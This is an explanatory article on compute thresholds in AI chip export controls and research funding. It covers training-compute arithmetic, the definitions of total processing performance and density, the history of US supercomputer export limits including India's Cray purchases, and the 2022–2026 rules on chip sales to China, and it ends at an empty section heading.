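# Compute thresholds in export controls and research funding, and who can do large-model research

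## How compute is counted and what a threshold does

Compute is the processing work that a computer can do or has done. In writing on AI, the word mostly refers to the work of graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar specialised chips, which companies and universities use to train AI models. A compute threshold is a numerical limit on chip performance, chip quantity, training operations or computing time. Different rules or grant terms apply to people above and below it.

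Two kinds of public policy rely heavily on compute thresholds. Export controls restrict the sale of goods abroad on security grounds, and since October 2022 the United States has used performance figures to decide which AI chips companies may send to China and a number of other countries. Public computing programmes give researchers time on shared machines, and many sort applicants by how much time they request. Officials who set one kind of threshold seldom consider the other, but both can affect a researcher who wants to train a large model. Together they partly determine who can do that work and in which countries.

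### Why large models need many chips

A language model consists of parameters, adjustable numbers that may run to many billions. In pre-training, the first and most compute-intensive stage of building such a model, a program feeds it text in small pieces called tokens (a short word, or part of a longer one) and nudges the parameters so that the model predicts the next token a little better. Nearly all of this is multiplication and addition. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a standard approximation gives the total for a training run:

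training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which is 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much work, which adds 4. The approximation leaves out some of the computation for long documents, and for models that switch on only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count. It is still good enough for a rough idea of who can afford what.

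Converting a number of operations into training time requires a chip's speed. The usual reference is Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, which has a theoretical peak of about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second. In a real training run, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so a well-run job might reach 40% of the peak, or about 396 trillion useful operations per second.

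By the formula, training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, the size of the smallest Llama 2 model that Meta released in 2023, takes 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP. At 40% of peak, one H100 would need 2.1 × 10^8 seconds, or about 59,000 hours. Computing grants use the same unit, the GPU-hour, which is one AI chip used for one hour. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, about the size of the larger Llama 3 model of April 2024, has 10 times the parameters and 7.5 times the tokens, so it takes 75 times the compute, which is 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP or about 4.4 million H100-hours.

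| | 7 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training operations | 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| H100-hours at 40% of peak | about 59,000 | about 4.4 million |
| Time on 8 H100s (one server) | 10 months | 63 years |
| Time on 512 H100s | 5 days | 1 year |
| Time on 4,096 H100s | 14 hours | 45 days |

Memory is the other reason for using many chips. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter, to hold the parameter, its pending correction and some running averages. For 70 billion parameters, that comes to 1.1 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so it takes 14 of them to hold all of this, and they have to exchange results constantly over very fast links. In practice, five hundred chips scattered over a hundred university departments therefore can't train a model that the same chips could train in one building.

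Both examples count only one successful run, leaving out failed runs, smaller trial models and the later stages that make a pre-trained model usable. A group with an allocation (an award of computing time) of exactly 59,000 H100-hours could train the smaller model once, and only if nothing went wrong. Both models are also far smaller than today's largest.

### Four quantities that rules limit

Rules and grants attach their numbers to four different things.

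A chip's performance is a speed, measured in operations per second. It suits export controls because a seller can look it up on the datasheet without knowing how the buyer plans to use the chip. Alone, it is a poor measure of training capacity, since a buyer with enough weaker chips still has a lot of compute.

The number of chips that a company, data centre or country holds is a closer measure of its computing capacity. Chips differ so much that rules based on these holdings tend to add up the chips' performance instead of counting them.

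People easily confuse the total number of operations in a training run with computing speed, partly because the abbreviations look alike. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper that argues for thresholds at which governments could pause AI development, distinguishes FLOP, the number of calculations in a run, from FLOP per second, a measure of speed.

A slow cluster can reach the same total training compute as a fast one by running for longer. A regulator cannot determine this total from the hardware alone, so it depends on the developer's records. Thresholds such as the EU AI Act's 10^25 FLOP place duties on model developers and do not ration chips. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing training thresholds and finds that none attaches any obligation to the stage when a finished model uses compute to answer questions.

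Grants allocate compute in GPU-hours, but how much computation a GPU-hour provides depends on the chip. An A100 performs roughly a third as many 16-bit operations per hour as its successor, the H100, so two programmes that each offer 50,000 GPU-hours may support very different amounts of research.

### Total processing performance and performance density

A datasheet can state a chip's speed in a dozen ways, and a rule has to settle on one. American rules come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines total processing performance, or TPP, as follows:

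TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. In each one, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. The industry counts this as two operations, which is why the formula has a 2, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the figure on the datasheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied.

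For the H100 at 16 bits, TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. At 8 bits the chip does twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long, so its TPP is the same. In a similar example from BIS, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with either 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. Where a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts. Speed gained by skipping zeros in the data does not count. Nvidia's headline figure for the H100 at 16 bits, 1,979 trillion operations per second, assumes such skipping and is double the figure used in the formula.

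TPP can also be added up across chips. The export regulations, as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile in August 2026, required licence applicants to sum the TPP of every chip in each item they wanted to export. Dividing a total by 15,832 converts it to H100-equivalents. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a November 2026 rule sets its threshold for data centres at 12 million TPP. That is about 758 H100-equivalents.

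Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's applicable die area in square millimetres. A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, and the applicable area includes only logic dies with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors, the kind in all recent advanced chips. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19.4.

A rule might need the second measure, density, because sellers could avoid a limit on TPP alone by making smaller chips. If Nvidia cut the H100 into four, each quarter would have a TPP of 3,958, which is under a limit of 4,800, and a buyer could order four times as many. The density of each quarter would still be 19.4. The 2023 rule therefore also covered chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their density was 5.92 or more.

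Neither measure includes memory or the links between chips. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but considerably more and faster memory, which makes it the better chip for many AI tasks. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of the controls up to 2025 and adds that datasheet peaks assume a clock speed that a chip can sustain only briefly. When BIS revised its policy on China in January 2026, it set a limit on memory bandwidth alongside the one on TPP.

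### Licences, exceptions and presumptions

An export licence is government permission for a particular export. It may set conditions on who uses the item and for what purpose, so a licensed machine can come with rules about which researchers may log in.

A licence exception lets a seller export without applying for a licence if it meets stated conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) included two for advanced chips. Notified Advanced Computing covered certain shipments to Macau and Country Group D:5 (countries under a US arms embargo, including China) and required the seller to notify BIS. Advanced Computing Authorized covered shipments of specified items to some other countries and required no notice.

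When no exception applies, the outcome of a licence application depends heavily on the presumption officials start from. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless there is an unusual reason to agree. They can also start from a presumption of approval, or from no presumption at all, which is called case-by-case review. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security applied a presumption of denial to advanced chips for Macau and Group D:5, and a presumption of approval to the other destinations that needed a licence. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country faced the presumption of denial wherever its data centre was.

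A presumption of denial can limit exports even if officials never refuse an application, because few companies will apply for a license they don't expect to get. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which moved some chips for China to case-by-case review, estimates 100 extra applications a year for this reason. The estimate was made for a paperwork calculation and does not cover how many applications would be approved.

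### Deemed exports and fundamental research

Under US law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's country and is called a deemed export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *What is a deemed export?* lists universities among the typical users of deemed-export licences. US citizens, permanent residents and certain protected individuals are exempt. For someone who has changed countries, separate Bureau guidance bases the export's destination on their most recent citizenship or permanent residence.

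For AI chips, "technology" here means only the know-how for developing or producing them. A Chinese doctoral student who submits a training job to an H100 cluster at an American university uses the chips but does not learn how to make them, so there is ordinarily no deemed export. Sending the same chips to a university in Beijing would require a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's regulation *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* excludes from export controls technology and software that come out of fundamental research, if the researchers intend to publish them. An older Bureau page, *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports*, defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly. Under a note to the regulation, the exclusion does not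 cover controlled technology that somebody releases to the researchers so that they can do the work.

Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports* says that most university research involves no deemed export. It also warns that the fundamental research exclusion does not automatically lift the controls on equipment. A laboratory can publish a new training method without asking permission, but planning to publish does not entitle it to ship a server full of H100s to a co-author in China.

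### What happens at the line

A threshold can treat nearly identical cases very differently. Chips with a TPP of 4,799 and 4,801 are practically the same, yet under a limit of 4,800 the seller of the faster one may need a licence and may not get it. The size of this difference depends on what rules apply above the threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, distinguishes strict thresholds, above which an activity is illegal, from regulated ones, above which it needs a licence or monitoring. Only four of the proposals contain numbers, and these vary widely. The lowest ban on training runs starts at 10^24 FLOP and the highest at 10^27. Training the 70-billion-parameter model above, which takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, would be illegal under the lowest ban, but two of the other proposals would not regulate it at all because their licensing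 or monitoring starts at 10^25.

People respond to a threshold by finding ways to stay under it. After the 2022 rule stopped sales of the A100 and H100 to China, Nvidia launched the A800 and H800, which Del Sozzo and colleagues describe as basically identical chips with slower connections or weaker 64-bit performance. Developers can also keep training runs below a threshold. *Beyond Training* cites four methods that Pistillo and Villalobos identified, including starting from a smaller pre-trained model and using more compute when the model runs. An applicant for computing time can trim a request until it fits an easier competition, and outsiders would find it hard to distinguish the trimmed project from one that was always that size.

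All of this assumes an upper limit, as in export rules, where it is better to be below the threshold. Some computing grants instead set a minimum request, to reserve scarce large machines for jobs that cannot run on smaller ones. A group with a modest project then has to enlarge it, find partners or look elsewhere.

A threshold can also affect people it does not cover. One commenter on the 2022 chip rules told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that companies without specialist knowledge would "over-comply" and give up legitimate trade. BIS did not accept that the rules were so hard to understand, but it simplified the chip calculation anyway.

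Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's data-centre chips has doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, a limit set at the performance of today's best chip will be about one eleventh of the best chip's performance in five years. Buyers who have to stay below the limit fall further behind everyone else even if the rule doesn't change.

Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of fewer operations. A laboratory under a fixed limit may therefore train better models each year even as it falls further behind the leaders. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes these efficiency gains as the most widely discussed structural threat to governing AI through compute, and quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted". It also reports that fine-tuning,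 the further training that adapts an existing model to a new use, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pre-training. For the 7-billion-parameter example, that is under 600 H100-hours. A group that could never get 59,000 hours could manage this if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters.

Officials can change the thresholds. The European Commission can update the AI Act's figure by delegated act, without a full vote in Parliament. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends an expert panel that meets regularly to revise such limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security can act faster because American law lets it change its export rules without prior notice or public comment. Its January 2026 revision took effect on the day it was published.

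## Supercomputer export limits before the AI rules

The United States limited exports by computing speed long before it wrote rules for AI chips. In the 1980s a supercomputer was a single large machine that cost ten million dollars or more, and only American and Japanese companies made the fastest models. Weather services wanted them for forecasting, but American officials worried that the same machines would help other countries design nuclear weapons, break codes or track submarines.

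In 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to coordinate their supercomputer sales. The arrangement was informal, according to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the US government. For seven years the two governments worked from a list of the ten or so fastest machines, and the US Commerce Department added new models once they passed 100 million floating-point operations per second (100 megaflops). The department published no rule, and manufacturers came to see its decisions as arbitrary.

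In 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a performance threshold, defining a supercomputer as any computer rated at 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) or more. Exporters calculated the rating by taking the peak rate of each arithmetic unit in the machine, scaling it by the length of the numbers (a 64-bit operation counted in full, a 32-bit one as two thirds) and combining the results, with some allowance for the connections between units. This measure was officially called composite theoretical performance. Like total processing performance (TPP), the measure in the AI chip rules, it was based only on the hardware specification. Unlike TPP, which rates a single chip, it rated a whole computer, and this later proved to be its main weakness.

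An export licence for a computer above the threshold came with safeguards that depended on the destination. The buyer might have to accept 24-hour surveillance, audits of the computer's activity records or restrictions on who could use it.

### India's two Crays

India wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. The leading manufacturer, Cray Research, was American, and the sale needed US government approval. The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* reported a tentative agreement on safeguards in December 1986, after a year of deadlock. India wanted at least two machines.

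India asked for the X-MP/24, but the United States would sell only the X-MP/14. In Cray's model numbers, the first digit gives the number of processors and the rest gives the memory in millions of words, so the permitted model had the same memory but half the processors. India accepted in October 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer* put the price at $20 million. The following month, a minister told parliament that the smaller machine met India's needs and that the Americans did not consider the larger one "releasable", according to the Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A* (1987).

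The computer went to the National Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasting in New Delhi. JTA's *U.S. refusing to allow sales of supercomputers to Israel* noted that India had promised to use it only for weather research. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that it stayed under direct American security until 1994. When Indian engineers asked to run urgent calculations for a combat aircraft and a missile, the centre turned them away. Cray later cited this as proof that the safeguards worked, but Goodman and colleagues say the safeguards shut out the scientific community in general. Washington did relax its position on the hardware, and by 1993 the centre was running an X-MP/216, which had two processors and four times the memory of the model it could not buy in 1987.

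Cray built the second supercomputer, a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, around 1990 but never delivered it, according to Auerbach (1993), reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021). American agencies argued for two years over how to prevent its use in weapons work. One proposal would have stationed Cray staff at the institute. India withdrew in December 1992. By then the technology was old and Cray could not find another buyer, so it used the machine to test spare parts.

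### PARAM and the claim of self-sufficiency

According to the popular account, which is partly true, America refused India a supercomputer, so India built its own and no longer needed to ask for one. In 1988 the Indian government founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), which still builds machines for India's public computing programme. Auerbach reports that the government appropriated $10 million for the work, about the price of a Cray, because it was tired of licensing battles. C-DAC introduced its best-known early machine, the PARAM 8600, in 1992.

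The dates don't quite fit the story, though. C-DAC was already four years old when the Bangalore sale collapsed, and Indian engineers had built a small four-processor computer in 1986, before the first Cray agreement. Goodman and colleagues attribute India's effort to both the high price of foreign supercomputers and the export conditions. C-DAC was also only one of several builders. A paper published by UNIDO, the UN's industrial development organisation, lists four other Indian designs, including one from the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, where no American safeguards could restrict its use.

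With 64 processors, the PARAM 8600 had a theoretical peak of 1.5 billion operations per second (1.5 gigaflops), about three times that of the Cray X-MP/24 that Washington had refused to export. Each of the X-MP/24's two processors could reach roughly 235 megaflops. Auerbach reports that the latest PARAM was 28 times as powerful as the Cray meant for Bangalore. This comparison seems to use theoretical peaks, because a 256-processor PARAM would have reached about 6 gigaflops, or 26 times the peak of one X-MP processor.

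Actual forecasting was harder because a weather model constantly passes results between neighbouring parts of the atmosphere, so many small processors spend much of their time waiting for each other. In *Modification of T21 Global Circulation Model for Implementation on Parallel-Processing System*, Dash and colleagues (1993) ran one on 16 processors of a different Indian machine and found it about 8 times slower than on a single X-MP processor. *Usability of parallel processing computers in numerical weather prediction* (Sinha and Nanjundiah, 1998) recounts that the government then invited the Indian builders to adapt the weather centre's own model, to find out whether their computers could handle large applications at all. C-DAC's team got it working on a PARAM, as Purohit and colleagues (1996) describe in *Global Spectral Medium-Range Weather Forecasting-Model on PARAM*.

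PARAM eventually overtook the Cray. Outlook India's *Param Aur Hum* reports that the PARAM 10000, which C-DAC unveiled in 1998, ran a ten-day forecast in 4 minutes 50 seconds, against 15 minutes on the X-MP, a design from the early 1980s. The PARAM's peak speed was some 200 times higher, but it ran this job only about three times as fast, although the forecast may have used only part of the machine.

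PARAM still depended on foreign suppliers. The 8600 used American i860 processors and British transputers, and a later model used chips from Sun Microsystems. The PARAM Padma, C-DAC's first machine to reach a trillion operations per second (one teraflop), used IBM's Power4. Computerworld's *India agency offers build to order supercomputer* reports that the United States still restricted exports of complete computers of that class to India. India could buy the processors but had to do the rest itself, including the software, for which C-DAC employed more than a hundred developers.

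India's most demanding users went back to American machines when they could. The Bangalore institute that lost its Cray had an IBM supercomputer by 1994, under a Commerce Department licence, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Made in America*. The weather centre, NCMRWF, records buying a Cray SV1 in 2001, a Cray X1E in 2006 and IBM systems after that. Denial therefore did not make India fully self-sufficient. India learned to design parallel computers, and it had a product cheap enough ($350,000, in Auerbach's report) to sell in Canada, Germany and Russia. Its researchers could use these machines without asking anyone for permission. But they still depended on imported chips, and in weather forecasting they waited about a decade for an Indian computer that was faster than the Cray.

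### Country tiers and rising limits

C-DAC's method of linking many ordinary processors was becoming the normal way to build fast computers, which made performance limits hard to maintain. Goodman and colleagues tried to work out where a limit could still make sense. It had to be above the speed of machines sold in such numbers that nobody could track them, because the government could not enforce a lower limit, and below the speed that important military work required. In mid-1995 they estimated the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS and expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997. The military applications they found began at about 7,000, with another group at 10,000. By their estimates, any enforceable limit would be too high to cover the first group within two years.

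The government largely followed their advice. The limit had already risen to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994, a compromise with Japan after the Clinton administration sought 2,000. In January 1996, new rules sorted countries into four tiers for computer exports by their record on weapons proliferation, their relations with the United States and the risk that they would pass the machines on to others.

| Tier | Countries | Licence rule in January 1996 |
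| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Mainly Western Europe and Japan | No licence |
| 2 | Much of Latin America, Africa, Asia and Eastern Europe | Licence above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50 countries, including China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia | Licence above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military ones |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and a few others | Exports essentially prohibited |

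Computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal 1995 to 42 in 1997, according to the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) also criticised the Stanford study for offering too little evidence that the machines were uncontrollable.

The Tier 3 limit for civilian buyers stayed at 7,000 MTOPS until 1999, and then the government announced five increases in less than three years. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), lists most of them.

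| Announced | Tier 3 limit for civilian buyers, in MTOPS |
| --- | --- |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 (now the same for military buyers) |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counts seven revisions of the export limit since 1993, which raised it nearly a thousandfold. The usual reason was that faster computers were becoming widely available on the market. Despite its title, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance for ECCN 3A981 with respect to controls on fingerprint analysis equipment* contains an explanation of the changes, written in about 1999. According to this explanation, manufacturers would soon be selling tens of thousands of computers rated at 2,000 MTOPS, a level classed as "high performance" in 1995, and security agencies could find no definite level at which computing power became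 militarily important.

A 1997 law required the President to justify each increase in the limit by reporting on foreign availability, military uses and the effect on national security. GAO repeatedly found these reports inadequate. The report for the increase to 190,000 MTOPS predicted that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors would be widely available in early 2002. GAO contacted the ten companies named in the report and found that only one was making such a server. Defense Department officials told GAO that the figure was based on the market and what the government thought it could control, not on what the computers could be used for. Little trade was at stake. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 licence applications for machines of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved 15.

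### Clusters and the argument over control

Clusters did more damage to the limits than fast individual computers. A cluster is a group of separate machines that a network and shared software turn into one system, and the rules rated each machine separately. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, at a time when the Tier 3 limit was 28,000. It included a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India. The auditors called the system of controls "ineffective" and MTOPS outdated. In January 2003 the government also lifted the licence requirement on general-purpose processors for civilian buyers in most countries. A Chinese company that needed a licence for a fast computer could now order the chips for one without asking. (The AI rules of 2022 put the limit on the chip itself.)

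Critics also doubted that much military work needed the restricted machines. Engineers had designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, on a 958-MTOPS Cray. The Wisconsin Project's *Pentagon urges reduction in controls on supercomputers* describes a Pentagon study that concluded that computers below the controllable level could handle nuclear weapons work.

Goodman and colleagues thought the limits were useful even if they stopped no one, because they made potential adversaries spend more money, effort and time than American users. Gary Milhollin, who directed the Wisconsin Project, a group opposed to nuclear proliferation, said the policy was vindicated when India had to build its own machine. He compared India to a man who can make a pistol but still has no claim to buy an assault rifle. Experts at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory told GAO that clusters were harder to run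 than to build, since operators without a vendor's software had to do much of the scheduling by hand. An October 2001 Defense Department analysis found that clusters did not match stand-alone machines, though other offices in the department disagreed. The State Department accepted that a few kinds of calculation ran badly on clusters but replied that most weapons work would only take "slightly longer".

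So the dispute was largely about how long a limit could delay access to computing power. The 1996 limit can't have delayed it by more than about eight years, because by 2004 a new desktop computer performed 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. The delay was shorter for anyone able to run clusters. Eight years could still matter to a weapons programme. The Energy Department concluded in 2001 that machines of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to China's nuclear designers.

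The case for oversight was weaker in practice. Licences set conditions on where a computer could be kept and what it could be used for, but American officials had to visit to check, and in China they could visit only with the government's permission. More than 700 checks were outstanding in 2002. Two evasions are known, and the United States learned of both only after the computers had been delivered. A Hong Kong distributor sold a Sun computer to a Chinese military research institute without a licence, and the computer went back to the United States in 1997. Russia obtained 16 IBM machines for a nuclear weapons laboratory and agreed, after two years of talks, to move them to a commercial centre in the same town. The export limit gave the United States stronger grounds to object in both cases.

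### Adjusted peak performance

By 2001 almost nobody defended MTOPS as a measure, but it was still part of the 1997 law. When the European Union proposed dropping it from the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 33 countries coordinated such controls, American officials said they could not agree, partly because of that law. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the law's computer provisions.

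The Wassenaar countries settled on a replacement in December 2005, and the United States adopted it on 24 April 2006, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) records. Adjusted peak performance (APP) counts only additions and multiplications of floating-point numbers at least 64 bits long. For each processor, the exporter calculates:

operations per clock cycle × clock cycles per second × weight

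and adds up the results. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers as the old Crays did, and 0.3 for all others. The unit is the weighted teraflop. Take a computer with 1,000 ordinary processors, each performing 4 operations per cycle at 2 billion cycles per second. Its raw peak is 8 teraflops and its APP is 2.4. A vector machine with the same raw peak has an APP of 7.2, so a single APP limit allows ordinary processors three times as much raw speed.

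Adopting the new unit did not settle where the limit should be. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the government's report on the limit again failed to address everything the law required. The tiers remained in the export regulations into the 2020s, after the new unit had replaced MTOPS, and King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia applied them to its licensed supercomputer.

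## Chip performance limits on sales to China, 2022 to 2026

In the 1990s American officials raised the export limit each time faster computers became common. The government took a different approach to AI chips. In September 2022 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its first performance limits on AI chips. It has changed its policy several times since, each time affecting particular products. In the table, TPP is total processing performance, and the other figures come from the manufacturers' specifications.

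| Chip | TPP | Links to other chips, GB/s | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | Sale to China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,039 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| Nvidia A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,039 | Free until October 2023 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 | Restricted from October 2022, case-by-case review from January 2026 |
| Nvidia H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 | Free until October 2023 |
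| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | Free until April 2025, then by licence |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 | Restricted until January 2026, then case-by-case review |
| AMD MI325X | 20,915 | 896 | 6,000 | Restricted until January 2026, then case-by-case review |
| Nvidia B300 | about 56,000 | 1,800 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

### October 2022: speed and links

The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and a data transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second in and out of the chip, not counting transfers to and from its memory. China could therefore still buy fast chips with slower links for jobs that fit on one or a few chips, but they would work less well in large training clusters, which depend on fast links.

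The A100 was only just over both limits. Nvidia made the A800 by cutting the A100's link speed by a third and leaving its computing speed unchanged. The H800 had the H100's full 16-bit computing speed but less than half its link speed. Nvidia also cut the H800's 64-bit performance from the H100's 67 trillion operations per second to 1 trillion. AI training hardly uses 64-bit arithmetic, but physics and climate simulations depend on it, so the H800 was close to useless for much of traditional scientific computing.

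The H800's slower links did modest damage to AI training. Tencent announced in April 2023 that a new cluster of H800s would train its largest language model in 4 days, down from 11 on its previous system. The best account of the slower links' effects comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes reserving 20 of each H800's 132 processing units for moving data between chips. The engineers also limited how many servers each token's data could travel to, and overlapped communication with calculation so that the chips spent less time waiting. Some of this would have been worth doing on H100s too, so 20 units is an upper estimate of the processing power lost to the export limit. The work also took engineers' time, and a company with fewer specialists might not have managed it.

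### October 2023: speed and density

BIS dropped the condition on links a year later and adopted performance density, TPP divided by chip area. For data-centre chips, the new rule created three bands:

| Band | TPP and density | Sale to China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Upper | TPP of 4,800 or more, or 1,600 or more with density of 5.92 or more | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
| Middle | TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 with density from 1.6 to 5.92, or 1,600 or more with density from 3.2 to 5.92 | Allowed after notifying BIS, unless it objected |
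| Lower | Anything else | No licence under this rule |

The A800 and H800 fell into the upper band because they had the same TPP as the chips they replaced. Nvidia then designed the H20, which meets neither test for the middle band. Its TPP of 2,368 is just below 2,400, and its die of 814 square millimetres gives it a density of about 2.9, below the threshold of 3.2. The smaller L20 came closer to the density limit, at about 3.14.

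This time Nvidia had to cut the computing speed, and the H20 performs only 15% as many 16-bit operations per second as the H100. The rule no longer covered links or memory, so Nvidia gave the H20 the same link speed as the H100 and faster memory. This made the H20 poor for training models but good for running them. Training the 7-billion-parameter example model from earlier would take about five and a half years on eight H20s, compared with ten months on eight H100s.

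To produce each token for a single user, a chip has to read all the model's parameters from memory. A model with 7 billion parameters occupies 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. An H100 can read that much at most 239 times a second and an H20 about 286 times, so the H20 produces text faster even though it calculates more slowly. Its advantage shrinks when it serves many users at once or processes long documents, because calculation then takes up more of the time.

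BIS set a separate, simpler limit for gaming cards, which many university laboratories use for small experiments, and restricted them only at a TPP of 4,800 or more. Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 4090, had a TPP of about 5,285. The company switched off roughly a tenth of its cores and sold this version in China as the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

### The H20 licence requirement

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. Officials set this limit by letter and did not publish a numerical rule. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for inventory and supply orders it could no longer use.

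The US government reversed course in July 2025 and said it would grant the licences. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay it 15% of their revenue from these sales. By then Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 and were discouraging companies from buying it. Nvidia reported H20 sales of only about $50 million for the quarter that ended in October. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the far more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%.

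### The January 2026 rule

Under the rule that followed, chips for China and Macau get case-by-case review if they have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Both limits are slightly above the specifications of AMD's MI325X, which the rule lists as an example alongside the H200. Nvidia's B200 and B300 exceed both limits and still face a presumption of denial. That presumption also still applies to all chips for buyers with a Chinese parent company but a data centre in another country.

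The Bureau of Industry and Security made it hard to repeat the A800 and the H20. A chip qualifies only if it was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. An exporter that wants case-by-case review also has to certify that:

- the sale will not delay American orders for advanced chips or take factory capacity away from chips for American users;
- no military, military-intelligence or weapons user will receive the chips or log in to them remotely;
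- it has given BIS a description of how the buyer screens its own customers, and a list of intended remote users in China and seven other countries;
- an independent American laboratory will test a sample from every shipment before it leaves the country.

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States, so Nvidia has to bring the chips there first. Janet Egan and James Sanders give one likely reason in *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The US constitution restricts taxes on exports, but routing the chips through the United States lets the government collect its 25% as an import tariff.

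The volume cap applies to each chip model separately. The total TPP of a model's shipments to China or Macau may not exceed 50% of the total TPP of that model that American customers have received since its launch. Taken literally, the cap for a model made only for China, such as the H20, is zero.

CNAS estimated what the cap would allow for the two chips that both fit the rule and pay the tariff. By its figures, Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s, and AMD had sold MI325Xs with the computing power of another 97,000. If 85% of these went to American users, the cap is:

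(2,000,000 + 97,000) × 0.85 × 0.5 ≈ 890,000 H200-equivalents

The figure would rise to 2.3 million if the government also licensed the H100 and every other chip below the limits. CNAS did not expect the lower figure to grow much, because American buyers had moved on to newer chips. The 85% is a rough estimate because it is based on the American share of the world's AI computing power outside China rather than on sales records. CNAS calls the rule a statement of current policy, because officials can change it, including the cap, or approve exports above the threshold.

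CNAS considers the certifications almost entirely unenforceable. TSMC's chief executive had said that its most advanced capacity was about three times short of demand, and the makers of high-bandwidth memory had sold most of their 2026 output, so it is hard to see how an exporter could show that H200s for China took nothing from American customers. The checks on remote users rely on companies such as Alibaba to report their own customers, even though Chinese law requires firms to assist the security services.

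### Licences and deliveries

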